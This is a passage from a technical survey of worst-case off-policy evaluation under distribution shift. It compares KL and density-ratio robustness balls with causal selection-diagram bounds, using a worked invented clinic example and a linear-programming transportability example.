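# Worst-case off-policy evaluation under shifts limited by a causal model

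## Policies, causal models and the worst-case value

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records of decisions made under a different rule. A hospital might want to know how patients would fare under a new treatment guideline before any doctor follows it. A search company might want to know how many clicks a new way of placing advertisements would bring. A controlled trial would answer either question, but trials are slow and expensive, and trying an untested rule on patients can be unethical. Old records are cheap, but they describe decisions made under the old rule, in the old population.

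Statisticians have had workable methods for handling the change of rule for decades. The change of population is harder, because usually nobody has data from the place or time where the rule will be used. One response is to compute a lower bound instead of a single estimate. This bound is the worst result the rule could produce in any population considered possible, so it depends on which populations are included. A causal model offers a way to specify them, because it divides the process behind the data into parts that can change separately.

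### Structural causal models

In a structural causal model, each variable's value is a function of its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms have a probability distribution. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, write the value of variable $V_i$ as $v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)$, where $pa_i$ is the values of its direct causes and $u_i$ is the noise. The function and its noise together form the variable's mechanism. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so a missing arrow means that one variable does not directly affect another. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, drew such a graph for the Bing search engine's advertising system. It has no arrow from the prices advertisers are charged to users' clicks, because users never see the prices.

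Consider a small invented clinic. Severity $Z$ is 1 for a severe case and 0 for a mild one, $A$ is 1 if the doctor treats the patient, and $Y$ is 1 if the patient recovers. Let $U_Z$, $U_A$ and $U_Y$ be independent random draws, each uniform between 0 and 1. Then

$$Z = 1[U_Z \le 0.3], \qquad A = 1[U_A \le e(Z)], \qquad Y = 1[U_Y \le m(Z,A)],$$

where $1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. So 30% of patients are severe. The doctors treated half of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones: $e(0)=0.5$ and $e(1)=0.8$. Treated patients recover with probability $m(0,1)=0.9$ if mild and $m(1,1)=0.5$ if severe. (The rates for untreated patients turn out not to matter here.)

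When the noise terms are independent, as *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) notes, the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism. For the clinic,

$$P(z,a,y) = P(z)\,\pi_b(a\mid z)\,P(y\mid z,a),$$

with $\pi_b$ for the behaviour policy, the rule that chose the logged actions. Probability theory allows other splits of the same distribution, for instance one that starts with $P(y)$ and continues with $P(z\mid y)$. But if more severe patients start arriving, both of those factors change, whereas in the causal split only $P(z)$ does. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states the general principle: changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, and every change in a distribution comes from a change in at least one mechanism.

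Adopting a new policy is a change of exactly this sort. It deletes the old action mechanism and puts the target policy $\pi(a\mid z)$ in its place:

$$P^{\pi}(z,a,y) = P(z)\,\pi(a\mid z)\,P(y\mid z,a).$$

The value of the policy is the expected reward under this new distribution, $V(\pi)=\sum_z P(z)\sum_a \pi(a\mid z)\,E[Y\mid z,a]$. Suppose the clinic's target policy is to treat everyone. Its value is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.5=0.78$.

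The assumption that the other mechanisms stay fixed can fail. Bottou and colleagues point out that showing too many irrelevant ads teaches users to ignore ads, so the click mechanism would change in response to the policy. They call the assumption that this does not happen an isolation assumption, and they advise monitoring extra quantities, such as human ratings of ad relevance, to see how well it holds. Similarly, treating everyone in the clinic could overstretch the staff.

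### Estimating the value from another policy's data

A contextual bandit is a one-step problem: see some inputs, choose an action and collect a reward. It suits decisions whose results show up quickly. For example, *APRIL* (2025) uses it for potassium and sodium repletion in patients.

In the clinic, the recovery rate among treated patients is 0.737, which is too low an estimate for the treat-everyone policy because the doctors treated severe cases more often. Severe cases make up 30% of all patients but 41% of the treated ones. Bottou and colleagues describe a real case in which such a comparison reversed the ranking of two treatments. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure in 83%, yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had used the less invasive procedure mostly on the easier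 cases.

Importance weighting repairs the mix. Multiply and divide by the behaviour policy inside the formula for the value:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{z,a,y} y\;\frac{\pi(a\mid z)}{\pi_b(a\mid z)}\;P(z)\,\pi_b(a\mid z)\,P(y\mid z,a)=E_{\text{log}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(A\mid Z)}{\pi_b(A\mid Z)}\,Y\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the logged distribution, so the analyst can estimate it by averaging weight times reward across the records. The factors $P(z)$ and $P(y\mid z,a)$ cancel in the ratio, so the analyst doesn't have to model how patients arrive or recover.

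| | Share of patients | Share treated in the log | Recovery if treated | Weight on a treated record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| Severe | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |

Untreated records get weight zero, since the target policy would never have produced them. The weighted average is $0.35\times2\times0.9+0.24\times1.25\times0.5=0.78$, as it should be.

The other basic estimator, often called the direct method, fits a model $\hat m(z,a)$ that predicts the reward from inputs and action, then averages $\sum_a\pi(a\mid z_i)\,\hat m(z_i,a)$ over the logged patients. It can be computed without knowing the behaviour policy, but errors in $\hat m$ carry over into the estimate. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) combines the two estimators by adding the average of $w_i\,(y_i-\hat m(z_i,a_i))$, the model's weighted errors on the logged actions,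 to the direct-method estimate. The result is unbiased if either the weights or the reward model is correct.

All of this requires overlap, which means that the behaviour policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the target policy would take. If the doctors had never treated a severe case, the log would contain no data for estimating the 0.5, and a reward model could only extrapolate. Thin overlap makes the importance-weighted estimate less precise. If the doctors had treated 1% of severe cases, each record of a treated severe case would carry a weight of 100, and the estimate would need about nineteen times as many records for the same precision.

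Bottou and colleagues tested the limits of weighting when a system randomises on purpose. On Bing, they randomly scaled the minimum score an ad needs for a prominent position, logged 22 million result pages over five weeks, and used the weights to predict the effects of other settings. The predictions closely matched the results from a separate slice of traffic where the minimum was lowered by about 18%. But the error bars widened sharply for settings outside the range the randomisation had explored.

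The estimators also need the absence of hidden confounding, meaning that no unrecorded variable influenced both the logged action and the reward. Suppose that the doctors also noticed frailty, $U$, and did not write it down. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, set out the difference between what the policy needs and what the log supplies. In the clinic's notation, with $do(a)$ for an action imposed from outside, it is

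$$P(y\mid z,do(a))=\sum_u P(y\mid z,a,u)\,P(u\mid z),\qquad P(y\mid z,a)=\sum_u P(y\mid z,a,u)\,P(u\mid z,a).$$

If doctors preferred to treat robust patients, the treated records overstate what treatment would do for everyone, and weighting by $Z$ cannot correct this. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the case of a coach who learns from an athlete's choices without knowing about the athlete's injury. The athlete, who knows about the injury, does not have this problem. The assumption is safest where software chose the actions from stored inputs, as in the recommendation systems mentioned in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023). In the clinic, the doctors acted only on severity, which they recorded.

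### Where a shift can enter

So far, only the policy has changed. A shift is a difference between the source population, where the data come from, and the target population, where the policy will operate. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found that "distributional shift" is used for both policy changes and population shifts. They argue that the ordinary gap between a logging policy and a learned one is not evidence that the environment changed. They also found that learning methods ranked differently depending on which component shifted, which is a good reason to name the component.

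Pearl and Bareinboim do this variable by variable. Two populations that share a graph differ at $V_i$ if the function differs, $f_i\neq f_i^*$, or the noise distribution does, $P(U_i)\neq P^*(U_i)$. (Their selection diagrams mark the suspect variables with extra nodes.)

The mildest case is a change in the population or input mix, meaning the variables at the root of the graph. If the clinic's share of severe cases becomes $q$, the value of treating everyone is $0.9-0.4q$, or 0.70 at $q=0.5$. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, someone wants to use the results of a Los Angeles trial in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, one reweights the age-specific effects by New York's ages. But suppose the recorded variable is language proficiency, which matters only as a stand-in for age. If the two cities have identical ages and New Yorkers merely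 acquire the language younger, no correction is needed. The recorded data would look the same if the ages did differ, so the decision to reweight has to come from causal knowledge.

A change in how a variable responds to its causes is more serious. If a resistant strain cuts recovery among treated severe patients from 0.5 to 0.4, the value falls to 0.75. Liao and colleagues observe that a change in the input mix alone does not change the best action for each kind of patient, as long as the policy may depend freely on the inputs. But a change in the reward mechanism can make a different action best.

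The noise can change as well. $U_Y$ collects everything about a patient's recovery that severity and treatment do not explain, and higher values are worse for the patient. Suppose that each patient in the target population gets the higher of two independent draws. The functions stay the same, but recovery among the treated drops from 0.9 to 0.81 for mild cases and from 0.5 to 0.25 for severe ones, and the value is 0.642. Nobody could tell this from a change in the function $m$ by looking only at recovery rates. The distinction matters for setting limits, because a change in the noise moves the mild and severe rates together, while a change in the function can affect only one of them.

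If the analyst knows the shift, evaluation is routine, because they can replace the old factor with the new one and recompute the policy's value. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows that the same holds for sequences of decisions in a partly observed environment, where a known shift leaves a standard planning problem with updated transition probabilities.

### The worst-case value

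Usually the analyst does not know the shift, and can at most say which ones are possible. Let the shift set $\mathcal Q$ be the collection of target distributions regarded as possible, and write $Y(\pi)$ for the reward when $\pi$ chooses the action. The worst-case value is

$$\underline V(\pi)=\inf_{Q\in\mathcal Q}E_Q[Y(\pi)],$$

the lowest value over the set, or the limit that the values approach if no member attains it. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, write each $Q$ as a product of uncertain mechanisms, which may vary, and well-identified ones, which stay at their logged form. In their motivating example a hospital analyst knows from the medical literature that LDL cholesterol raises the risk of cardiovascular events, but not by how much, and wants the worst-case number of events under each treatment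 regime.

If the true target distribution lies in $\mathcal Q$, the policy's real value is at least $\underline V(\pi)$. Enlarging $\mathcal Q$ makes that condition more credible, but it can lower the bound and never raise it. For example, a lower bound of zero on a recovery rate always holds but gives no information. Ek and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their limits on patients' losses, where weaker assumptions are more credible but yield less informative limits.

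Some of that looseness is avoidable. A bound is valid if no model consistent with the data and assumptions gives a value below it. It is sharp if some such model also attains or approaches it, so that only new information could improve it. Suppose the clinic's managers believe that either the severe share could rise to 0.5 or the resistant strain could arrive, but not both. Taking the worst form of each part separately simplifies the computation and gives $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.4=0.65$, which is valid. The sharp bound is 0.70, five points higher, because no permitted population combines the two changes.

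Sharpness generalises the older idea of identifiability. In Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, a causal quantity is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the data must also agree on that quantity. Its sharp lower and upper bounds are then equal. Otherwise, they are the ends of the range of values consistent with the data and assumptions.

### Sampling error and uncertainty about the shift

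A worst-case value looks a bit like the bottom of a confidence interval, and it is easy to confuse them. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, split the total error of an estimate into a sampling part and a distributional part. For a policy,

$$\hat V-V_{\text{target}}=(\hat V-V_{\text{source}})+(V_{\text{source}}-V_{\text{target}}).$$

As Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, note, p-values and confidence intervals measure only the uncertainty due to sampling. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann work out a case where both parts are visible. Data come from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the target may be any distribution within Kullback–Leibler divergence $\delta$ of it (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another). An interval for the target mean is then

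$$\bar X\pm\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{2\delta}\right),$$

where $z$ is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. The second term arises because moving the mean of such a distribution by $d$ costs a divergence of $d^2/2$. Take $\delta=0.02$. With 100 observations both terms are about 0.2. With 10,000 the first has shrunk to 0.02 and the second is still 0.2.

The same happens in the clinic example. With 10,000 records, importance weighting estimates the 0.78 to within about 0.018 at 95% confidence, and with a million records to within 0.002. If half of next year's patients are severe, the estimate is off by 0.08 in both cases. *Calibrated inference* (2022) notes that, to account for a perturbation of fixed size, the ordinary interval would need to be widened by a factor that grows without limit as the data accumulate.

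The word "pessimism" can also be confusing here. Liao and colleagues optimise a worst case over a set of models too, but their set reflects what finite data leave uncertain about the target population. It shrinks as records accumulate, whereas a shift set shrinks only if someone learns more about the target. In practice an analyst has to deal with both kinds of uncertainty, because the worst-case value must itself be estimated from a finite sample.

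In the robust-bandit literature, the most common way to limit the shift is to restrict only the distance between the target distribution and the logged one. Avery and colleagues object that the resulting set can include distributions with negative ages. Causal approaches restrict the mechanisms instead, but they differ in how. One lets a few named mechanisms change arbitrarily and holds the rest fixed, and another searches a fully specified network for the most damaging mechanism. More cautious proposals cap how far the population or input mix can move. For example, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann shift the distribution of one variable and keep everything conditional on it unchanged. Avery and colleagues put intervals around the coefficients of each uncertain mechanism. Another option is to keep the functions fixed and limit the change in the noise. Ek and colleagues address logs that may be confounded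 by capping the factor by which unrecorded information could have altered the odds of treatment.

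## Limiting only the distance from the logged data

Any causal restriction on the shift can be wrong. If the analyst's graph leaves out an arrow or holds fixed a mechanism that changes, the true target population may lie outside the shift set, and the analyst cannot detect this from the log. An alternative is to use no graph for the shift and include in the shift set every distribution within a stated distance of the one the policy would face today, regardless of what caused the shift.

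Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, motivate limiting only the distance from the logged data with the example of an American retailer about to enter Europe. The new customers differ in age and education, and even customers with the same recorded traits may want different things. Young, educated Americans might pay for cloud storage while the same group elsewhere, under different privacy rules, prefers flash drives. The retailer has no record of the cultural and political factors behind such differences and can't list them, so it can't include them in a causal graph. Blanchet and colleagues call this an "unknown unknown" and describe the shift only by its size.

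This approach still needs the causal assumptions of overlap and no hidden confounding to estimate from the log how the target policy would perform today. But it assumes nothing about which mechanisms will change.

### Two balls and their dual forms

Let $P$ be the current joint distribution of the inputs and of the reward each action would bring. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a shifted distribution $Q$ from $P$ is the average log density ratio,

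$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=E_Q\!\left[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\right],$$

and the KL ball of radius $r$ contains every $Q$ with $D(Q\|P)\le r$. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. The density-ratio ball caps the ratio itself, $dQ/dP\le 1/\alpha$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, no outcome can become more than twice as likely. A KL ball has no such cap, so a rare outcome can become many times more common if the average log ratio stays small.

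Nobody can search through all these distributions one by one, but each problem has a dual form, an equivalent maximisation over a single number. Write $Y$ for the reward under the policy, and let expectations without a subscript be under $P$. For the KL ball, take any $a>0$ and define a tilted distribution $P_a$ with density ratio $\exp(-Y/a)/E[\exp(-Y/a)]$, which makes low rewards more likely. Expanding the definition of the divergence gives

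$$D(Q\,\|\,P_a)=D(Q\,\|\,P)+\frac{E_Q[Y]}{a}+\log E[e^{-Y/a}].$$

A divergence is never negative. Multiplying by $a$, rearranging and using $D(Q\|P)\le r$ gives $E_Q[Y]\ge -a\log E[e^{-Y/a}]-ar$. This holds for every $a$, and it is an equality when $Q=P_a$ and $P_a$ lies exactly at distance $r$. So

$$\underline V_{\text{KL}}=\sup_{a\ge 0}\left\{-a\log E[e^{-Y/a}]-ar\right\},$$

where $a=0$ stands for the lowest possible reward, which is the answer once $r$ is large enough for all the probability to move there.

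For the density-ratio ball, let $w=dQ/dP$, which lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and averages 1. For any number $\eta$,

$$E_Q[Y]=\eta-E[w(\eta-Y)]\ge \eta-\tfrac1\alpha E[(\eta-Y)_+],$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Equality holds if $\eta$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the reward and $w$ equals $1/\alpha$ below it and 0 above it. Hence

$$\underline V_{\text{ratio}}=\sup_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\tfrac1\alpha E[(\eta-Y)_+]\right\}.$$

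This is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of rewards, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2022) gives a dual for any distance of the form $E[f(dQ/dP)]$ with $f$ convex, and both formulas are special cases of it.

In the clinic the reward is 1 or 0, so only the share of failures matters. Under the treat-everyone policy it is 22%. At a KL radius of 0.1 nats, the worst share $f$ solves

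$$f\log\frac{f}{0.22}+(1-f)\log\frac{1-f}{0.78}=0.1,$$

so failures rise to about 42% and the value falls from 0.78 to about 0.58. The dual form gives the same number at $a\approx1.06$.

| KL radius (nats) | Worst share of failures | Worst-case value | Density-ratio cap giving the same value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28% | 0.72 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 0.58 | 1.91 |
| 0.2 | 51% | 0.49 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.31 | 3.13 |
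| 1.51 or more | 100% | 0 | 4.55 |

A radius of 0.01 nats already lowers the worst-case value by six points, because for a small radius $r$ the loss is roughly $\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$. This loss grows with the variance of the reward, which is why the robust policies in both groups' simulations preferred actions with steadier rewards.

A third distance is optimal transport, also called the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. If $c(x,x')$ is the cost of turning outcome $x$ into $x'$, and $y(x)$ is the reward in $x$, the dual is

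$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{E\Big[\inf_{x'}\big(y(x')+\lambda\,c(x,x')\big)\Big]-\lambda r\right\}.$$

If the distance between a recovery and a failure is 1, the clinic's bound is $0.78-r$, or zero once $r$ exceeds 0.78. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) uses the Wasserstein distance because KL divergence ignores how similar two outcomes are, and becomes infinite if the target contains values that were impossible in the source. However, the Wasserstein bound is slower to compute because it requires an extra optimisation inside the expectation.

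### Estimating the bound from logged data

The KL dual needs only one unknown quantity, $E[e^{-Y/a}]$ under the target policy, and importance weights can supply it. Blanchet and colleagues use

$$\hat W(a)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-Y_i/a}}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the importance weight of record $i$, and then maximise $-a\log\hat W(a)-ar$ by Newton's method. They prove that the estimate is asymptotically normal around the true worst-case value, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. By their variance formula, 10,000 clinic records would pin down the 0.58 to within about 0.013 at 95% confidence.

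Kallus and colleagues show that the estimator breaks down without dividing by the sum of the weights. If one divides by $n$ instead, $\hat W(a)$ approaches the average weight as $a$ grows, and if that average is below $e^{-r}$, the "lower bound" goes to infinity. With 100 clinic records and $r=0.1$, this would occur in roughly one sample in seven.

Blanchet and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the behaviour policy. Usually the analyst has to estimate it, and flexible machine-learning estimates can converge slowly, which makes the bound converge slowly too. Ordinary doubly robust evaluation addresses this by adding a reward model, but here the model would have to predict $e^{-Y/a}$, a different target for every $a$. Kallus and colleagues therefore first compute a rough $a$ from the weighted estimator. They fit two regressions at that value only, one for $e^{-Y/a}$ and one for $Y e^{-Y/a}$,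 and then solve for the final $a$ and the bound with a doubly robust correction. Small errors in either the regressions or the behaviour policy have no first-order effect on the result. The product of the behaviour-policy error and the combined error of the regressions and the rough $a$ has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, so each can converge at about $n^{-1/4}$. Under that condition, no regular estimator has a smaller asymptotic variance than theirs.

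In their simulations with five actions and radii from 0.1 to 0.3, the doubly robust estimator had lower error than the weighted one in large samples. With about 10,000 records or more, it did about as well with an estimated behaviour policy as methods that used the true one. It could be less stable when a small sample was combined with an unknown behaviour policy and a large radius.

### Observational data, prices and language models

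Three papers from 2026 extend these ideas, but only one keeps the joint ball. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, learns treatment rules from observational records using KL, chi-square and density-ratio balls. The gap between the learned rule's worst-case value and the best available one shrinks at about $n^{-1/2}$ if the product of the two models' errors shrinks at that rate too. For KL and small chi-square balls, the rate can approach $1/n$ when few people have a treatment effect near zero. Mandal's ball allows only the distribution of the inputs to shift and keeps the treatment effect at each input fixed.

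For the experiment, Mandal simulated data modelled on GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme, so that treatment helped better-educated people more in the three training counties and less in the three test counties. The density-ratio version did significantly better than the non-robust rule in two of the test counties, Alameda and Butte. This is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't explain it, because the ball doesn't include a reversed treatment effect.

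In *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) keep the joint KL ball and extend it to continuous prices. Almost no logged price exactly matches the new policy's price, so they weight each record by how close the two prices are. Their evaluation method keeps the efficiency guarantee, but at a slower rate that depends on the width of the price window. For learning, the worst-case revenue gap shrinks at about $T^{-1/3}$ or $T^{-2/5}$ in the number of records $T$, depending on how smooth demand is, compared with $T^{-1/4}$ in earlier robust work. On hotel searches from Expedia, their policy scored 6.35 in an adversarial stress test, compared with 6.25 for the earlier robust method and 6.20 for a non-robust one. The standard errors are between 0.6 and 0.9, so these scores are no real evidence of a difference.

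Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use human ratings of one language model's answers to evaluate a newer model. Importance weights fail here because the probability of a long answer is a product of many small factors, so most ratios end up near zero. They use optimal transport to reweight the rated answers until they resemble the new model's answers in meaning, then use the weighted ratings to correct automated judges' scores. The estimate is consistent if either the reweighting or the judges' scores converge to the truth. The method beat the baselines in their tests, and groups of weaker judges sometimes did better than a stronger one. But it needs unrated answers from the new model, so the shift is no longer unknown, and it produces a corrected estimate rather than a worst-case one.

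### What the ball lets in

The main complaint about a joint ball is that it contains changes no real process would produce. Avery and colleagues' example of negative ages applies to a KL or density-ratio ball only if the starting distribution already gives negative ages some probability, as a fitted normal curve would. The problem is subtler in the clinic example, where the worst case at 0.1 nats raises severe cases from 30% to 40% of patients and lowers recovery from 0.9 to 0.78 among mild cases and from 0.5 to 0.28 among severe cases. All three get worse together because the tilt reweights patients by whether they will recover, which an ordinary change in referrals would not do. The worst case would lower the recovery rate among mild cases even if the managers were certain that the treatment works equally well on those cases everywhere.

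The ball also can't encode what the managers know about combinations. Raising the severe share to one half gives a distance of 0.087 nats from the logged data, and the resistant strain alone gives 0.006. Both together give 0.097, so the ball includes the combination that the managers had ruled out. The worst case in the ball is still seven points below that combination.

Defenders of the ball can reply that many real shifts are diffuse. When dozens of unrecorded factors each move a little, a population in which everything is slightly worse is not so far-fetched, and a small ball may describe it better than any list of suspect mechanisms. Their best evidence is Blanchet and colleagues' study of 180,002 Michigan voters, where the actions were letters urging people to vote and the reward was a vote minus a cost for the action. They trained rules on all but one of 101 cities, tested them on the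 city left out, and repeated this for every city. At the fifth percentile of cities, the ordinary rule's reward was −0.110 and the reward of the robust rule with radius 0.2 was −0.079. Their average rewards were similar. The differences between cities were real, but the gain was modest, and the study did not check whether the rules' lower bounds held.

The reply is weak for larger shifts. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary unknown shift "hopeless" in general. They instead assume partial knowledge of the target population, for example that its average age is between 40 and 45. To account for the shift, they move the training distribution to the nearest one that satisfies this, and then put a KL ball around the result. The ball only has to cover sampling error, for which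 there is a statistical theory.

### Choosing the radius

An analyst with data from several populations can measure the distances between them. Blanchet and colleagues repeatedly held out a fifth of the cities and estimated the KL divergence between those cities and the rest. They first had to group birth years, because a year that appears only among the held-out cities makes the divergence infinite. Each estimate was the sum of a term for voters' characteristics and a term for how voters respond. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

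This method is sensible, but probably too optimistic for a policy meant for a single city. KL divergence is convex, so a pool of cities is never further from the rest than its members are on average. The method also assumes that the next city differs from the known ones in about the way they differ from each other, and the retailer entering Europe doesn't know whether that is true.

The estimate also depends on which variables the analyst records. Suppose the clinic also logs which of two entrances each patient uses, and the split is even now but will be 80 to 20 in the target population, for reasons unrelated to health. That adds 0.19 nats to the measured distance. If the radius was 0.1, it is now 0.29, and the worst-case value falls from 0.58 to 0.43, although no patient is any worse off. The value falls because the divergence includes every recorded difference, and the worst-case calculation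 assumes that the whole divergence goes toward causing failures.

Blanchet and colleagues also suggest treating the lost value as an insurance premium. The decision-maker computes the best worst-case value at each radius and picks the largest radius that keeps the loss within a set limit. This shows how much protection is possible within that limit, but not how much is needed. At radius 0.4, the learned voting rule sent almost nobody a letter. In Xu and colleagues' pricing problem, if 95% of visitors buy nothing, any radius of about 0.051 or more allows a population with no sales, so the bound on revenue is zero.

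Blanchet and colleagues write that choosing the radius is "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure". Mandal also leaves the choice to the analyst, and suggests that analysts could one day calibrate the radius using a small sample from the target population or the variation between sites.

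## Letting named mechanisms change without limit

In the approach of Pearl, Bareinboim and their colleagues, the analyst names the mechanisms that may differ between the source and target populations and assumes that all others are identical. The differences can be of any size, so the analyst doesn't need to know how large they will be or choose a radius. For example, a hospital that expects different referrals would let the mix of mild and severe cases change in any way but keep the recovery rates at their logged values. The analyst still has to be right about which mechanisms will stay the same.

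### Selection diagrams and transportability

A selection diagram records these assumptions. It is the causal graph with an extra node $S_V$, and an arrow from it to $V$, for every variable $V$ whose function or noise distribution may differ between the populations. Omitting a node is the stronger assumption, because it means that the variable has the same function and noise distribution in both populations. Park and Lee (2026) warn in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that matching distributions of the observed variables don't establish that the functions and noise distributions are the same. They add that if an unrecorded cause of two variables changes, both variables need a node.

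A quantity is transportable if the source data and the selection diagram determine its value in the target population. Transportability extends identifiability to several populations.

In the clinic, severity $Z$ affects treatment $A$, and both affect recovery $Y$. The position of the selection node determines what the analyst can conclude about the value of treating everyone in the target population.

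| Selection node at | What may differ | Value of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | How doctors choose treatments | Exactly 0.78 |
| $Z$ | The share of severe cases | Between 0.5 and 0.9 |
| $Y$ | How patients respond | Between 0 and 1 |

A node at $A$ doesn't affect a policy's value because the policy replaces that mechanism. With a node at $Z$, the share of severe cases $q$ can be anything, and the value $0.9-0.4q$ is lowest when every patient is severe. So the worst-case value of a policy is its value for the kind of patient who does worst under it. If the target hospital can report its share of severe cases, the analyst can again compute the value exactly. With a node at $Y$, a population in which nobody recovers is consistent with everything the analyst knows. Every policy then has a worst-case value of zero, so the bound can't rank them.

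The bound of 0.5 covers a very large shift, to a population in which every patient is severe. The KL divergence of that population from the logged one is about 1.2 nats, and the worst-case value over a joint KL ball of that radius is about 0.06. A change in an irrelevant variable, such as which entrance patients use, lowered the KL-ball bound but does not affect the bound of 0.5.

The weakness is that each mechanism is either fixed or completely free. The resistant strain lowers the true value only to 0.75, but the managers could allow for it only by putting a node at $Y$, which would drop their bound to zero.

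More data can sometimes solve this problem. Suppose another hospital has already treated patients with the strain, and they respond to treatment exactly as the target population will, but the hospital has a different mix of patients. If the target's mix is the same as the clinic's, the analyst can take $P(z)$ from the clinic and the recovery rates from the other hospital. If those rates are 0.9 and 0.4, the value is exactly $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.4=0.75$, even though neither the clinic nor the hospital matches the target in both patient mix and recovery rates.

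Recording an intermediate step can also help. Let $B$ be whether the infection clears, and suppose that treatment affects recovery only through $B$ and that no unrecorded variable affects both $B$ and recovery. Say treatment clears 80% of mild infections and 75% of severe ones. Mild patients always recover if the infection clears and recover half the time if it doesn't. For severe patients, the rates are 60% and 20%. These numbers reproduce the logged recovery rates of 0.9 and 0.5. The strain now needs a node only at $B$. In the worst case no infection clears, and the value is $0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.2=0.41$, which is still pessimistic but much better than zero.

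### Response types and canonical models

Simple formulas like these are harder to find in larger graphs, especially when hidden causes link several variables. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) give a general method in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. They call a target quantity partially transportable if the source distributions and the selection diagram yield a bound on it that holds in every compatible set of structural causal models. They apply the method to a classifier's error rate in an unseen population, so they look for upper bounds.

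The noise terms could have any distribution in any number of dimensions, but most of this variety makes no difference to the search, an idea that goes back to Balke and Pearl. If $Y$ is binary and has one binary cause $X$, fixing the noise turns $f_Y$ into one of four functions of $X$: always 0, always 1, copy $X$, or reverse $X$. Each of these functions is called a response type. A canonical model replaces the original noise with a probability distribution over response types, and it can reproduce any distribution that the original model could, including the results of interventions. A variable without observed causes has one response type for each of its values.

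Jalaldoust and colleagues' two-variable example shows how this gives a bound. $X$ affects $Y$, and a hidden variable affects both. The target population shares the mechanism of $Y$ with source population 1 and the mechanism of $X$ with source population 2, so there is a selection node at $X$ relative to source 1 and at $Y$ relative to source 2. The classifier being assessed predicts the opposite of $X$. Under the example's functions, it is wrong in 9.5% of cases in source 1 and about 5.5% in source 2.

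Each population gets a canonical model with eight cells, one for each combination of the two values of $X$ and the four response types of $Y$. Write $q^1(x,r)$ and $q^*(x,r)$ for the cell probabilities in source 1 and the target. The classifier errs when $Y=X$, so the program is

$$\max \sum_{x,r:\;r(x)=x} q^*(x,r)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{r:\;r(x)=y} q^1(x,r)=P^1(x,y),\qquad \sum_x q^*(x,r)=\sum_x q^1(x,r),\qquad \sum_r q^*(x,r)=P^2(x),$$

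with all cells non-negative. These constraints make the model of source 1 match its data, give $Y$ the same distribution of response types in the target as in source 1, and give $X$ the same distribution in the target as in source 2. The rest of source 2's data drops out, because its mechanism for $Y$ tells the analyst nothing about the target. Everything is linear in the unknown cells, so an ordinary linear-programming solver finds the maximum.

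The functions in the example give $P^1(0,0)=P^1(1,1)=0.0475$, $P^1(0,1)=0.1825$, $P^1(1,0)=0.7225$ and $P^2(X=0)=0.86$. This is one worst case:

| | $Y$ always 0 | $Y$ always 1 | $Y$ copies $X$ | $Y$ reverses $X$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1, $X=0$ | 0 | 0.1825 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Source 1, $X=1$ | 0.7225 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Target, $X=0$ | 0.7225 | 0.0425 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.86 |
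| Target, $X=1$ | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

The classifier is right only in the cell with probability 0.0425, so its error is 0.9575. No higher error is possible. The 18.25% of source 1 with $X=0$ and $Y=1$ must be of the type "always 1" or "reverses $X$". The classifier is always right about the type that reverses $X$, and it is wrong about the type "always 1" only when $X=1$, which happens in 14% of the target. So at least $18.25\% - 14\% = 4.25\%$ of its predictions are correct.

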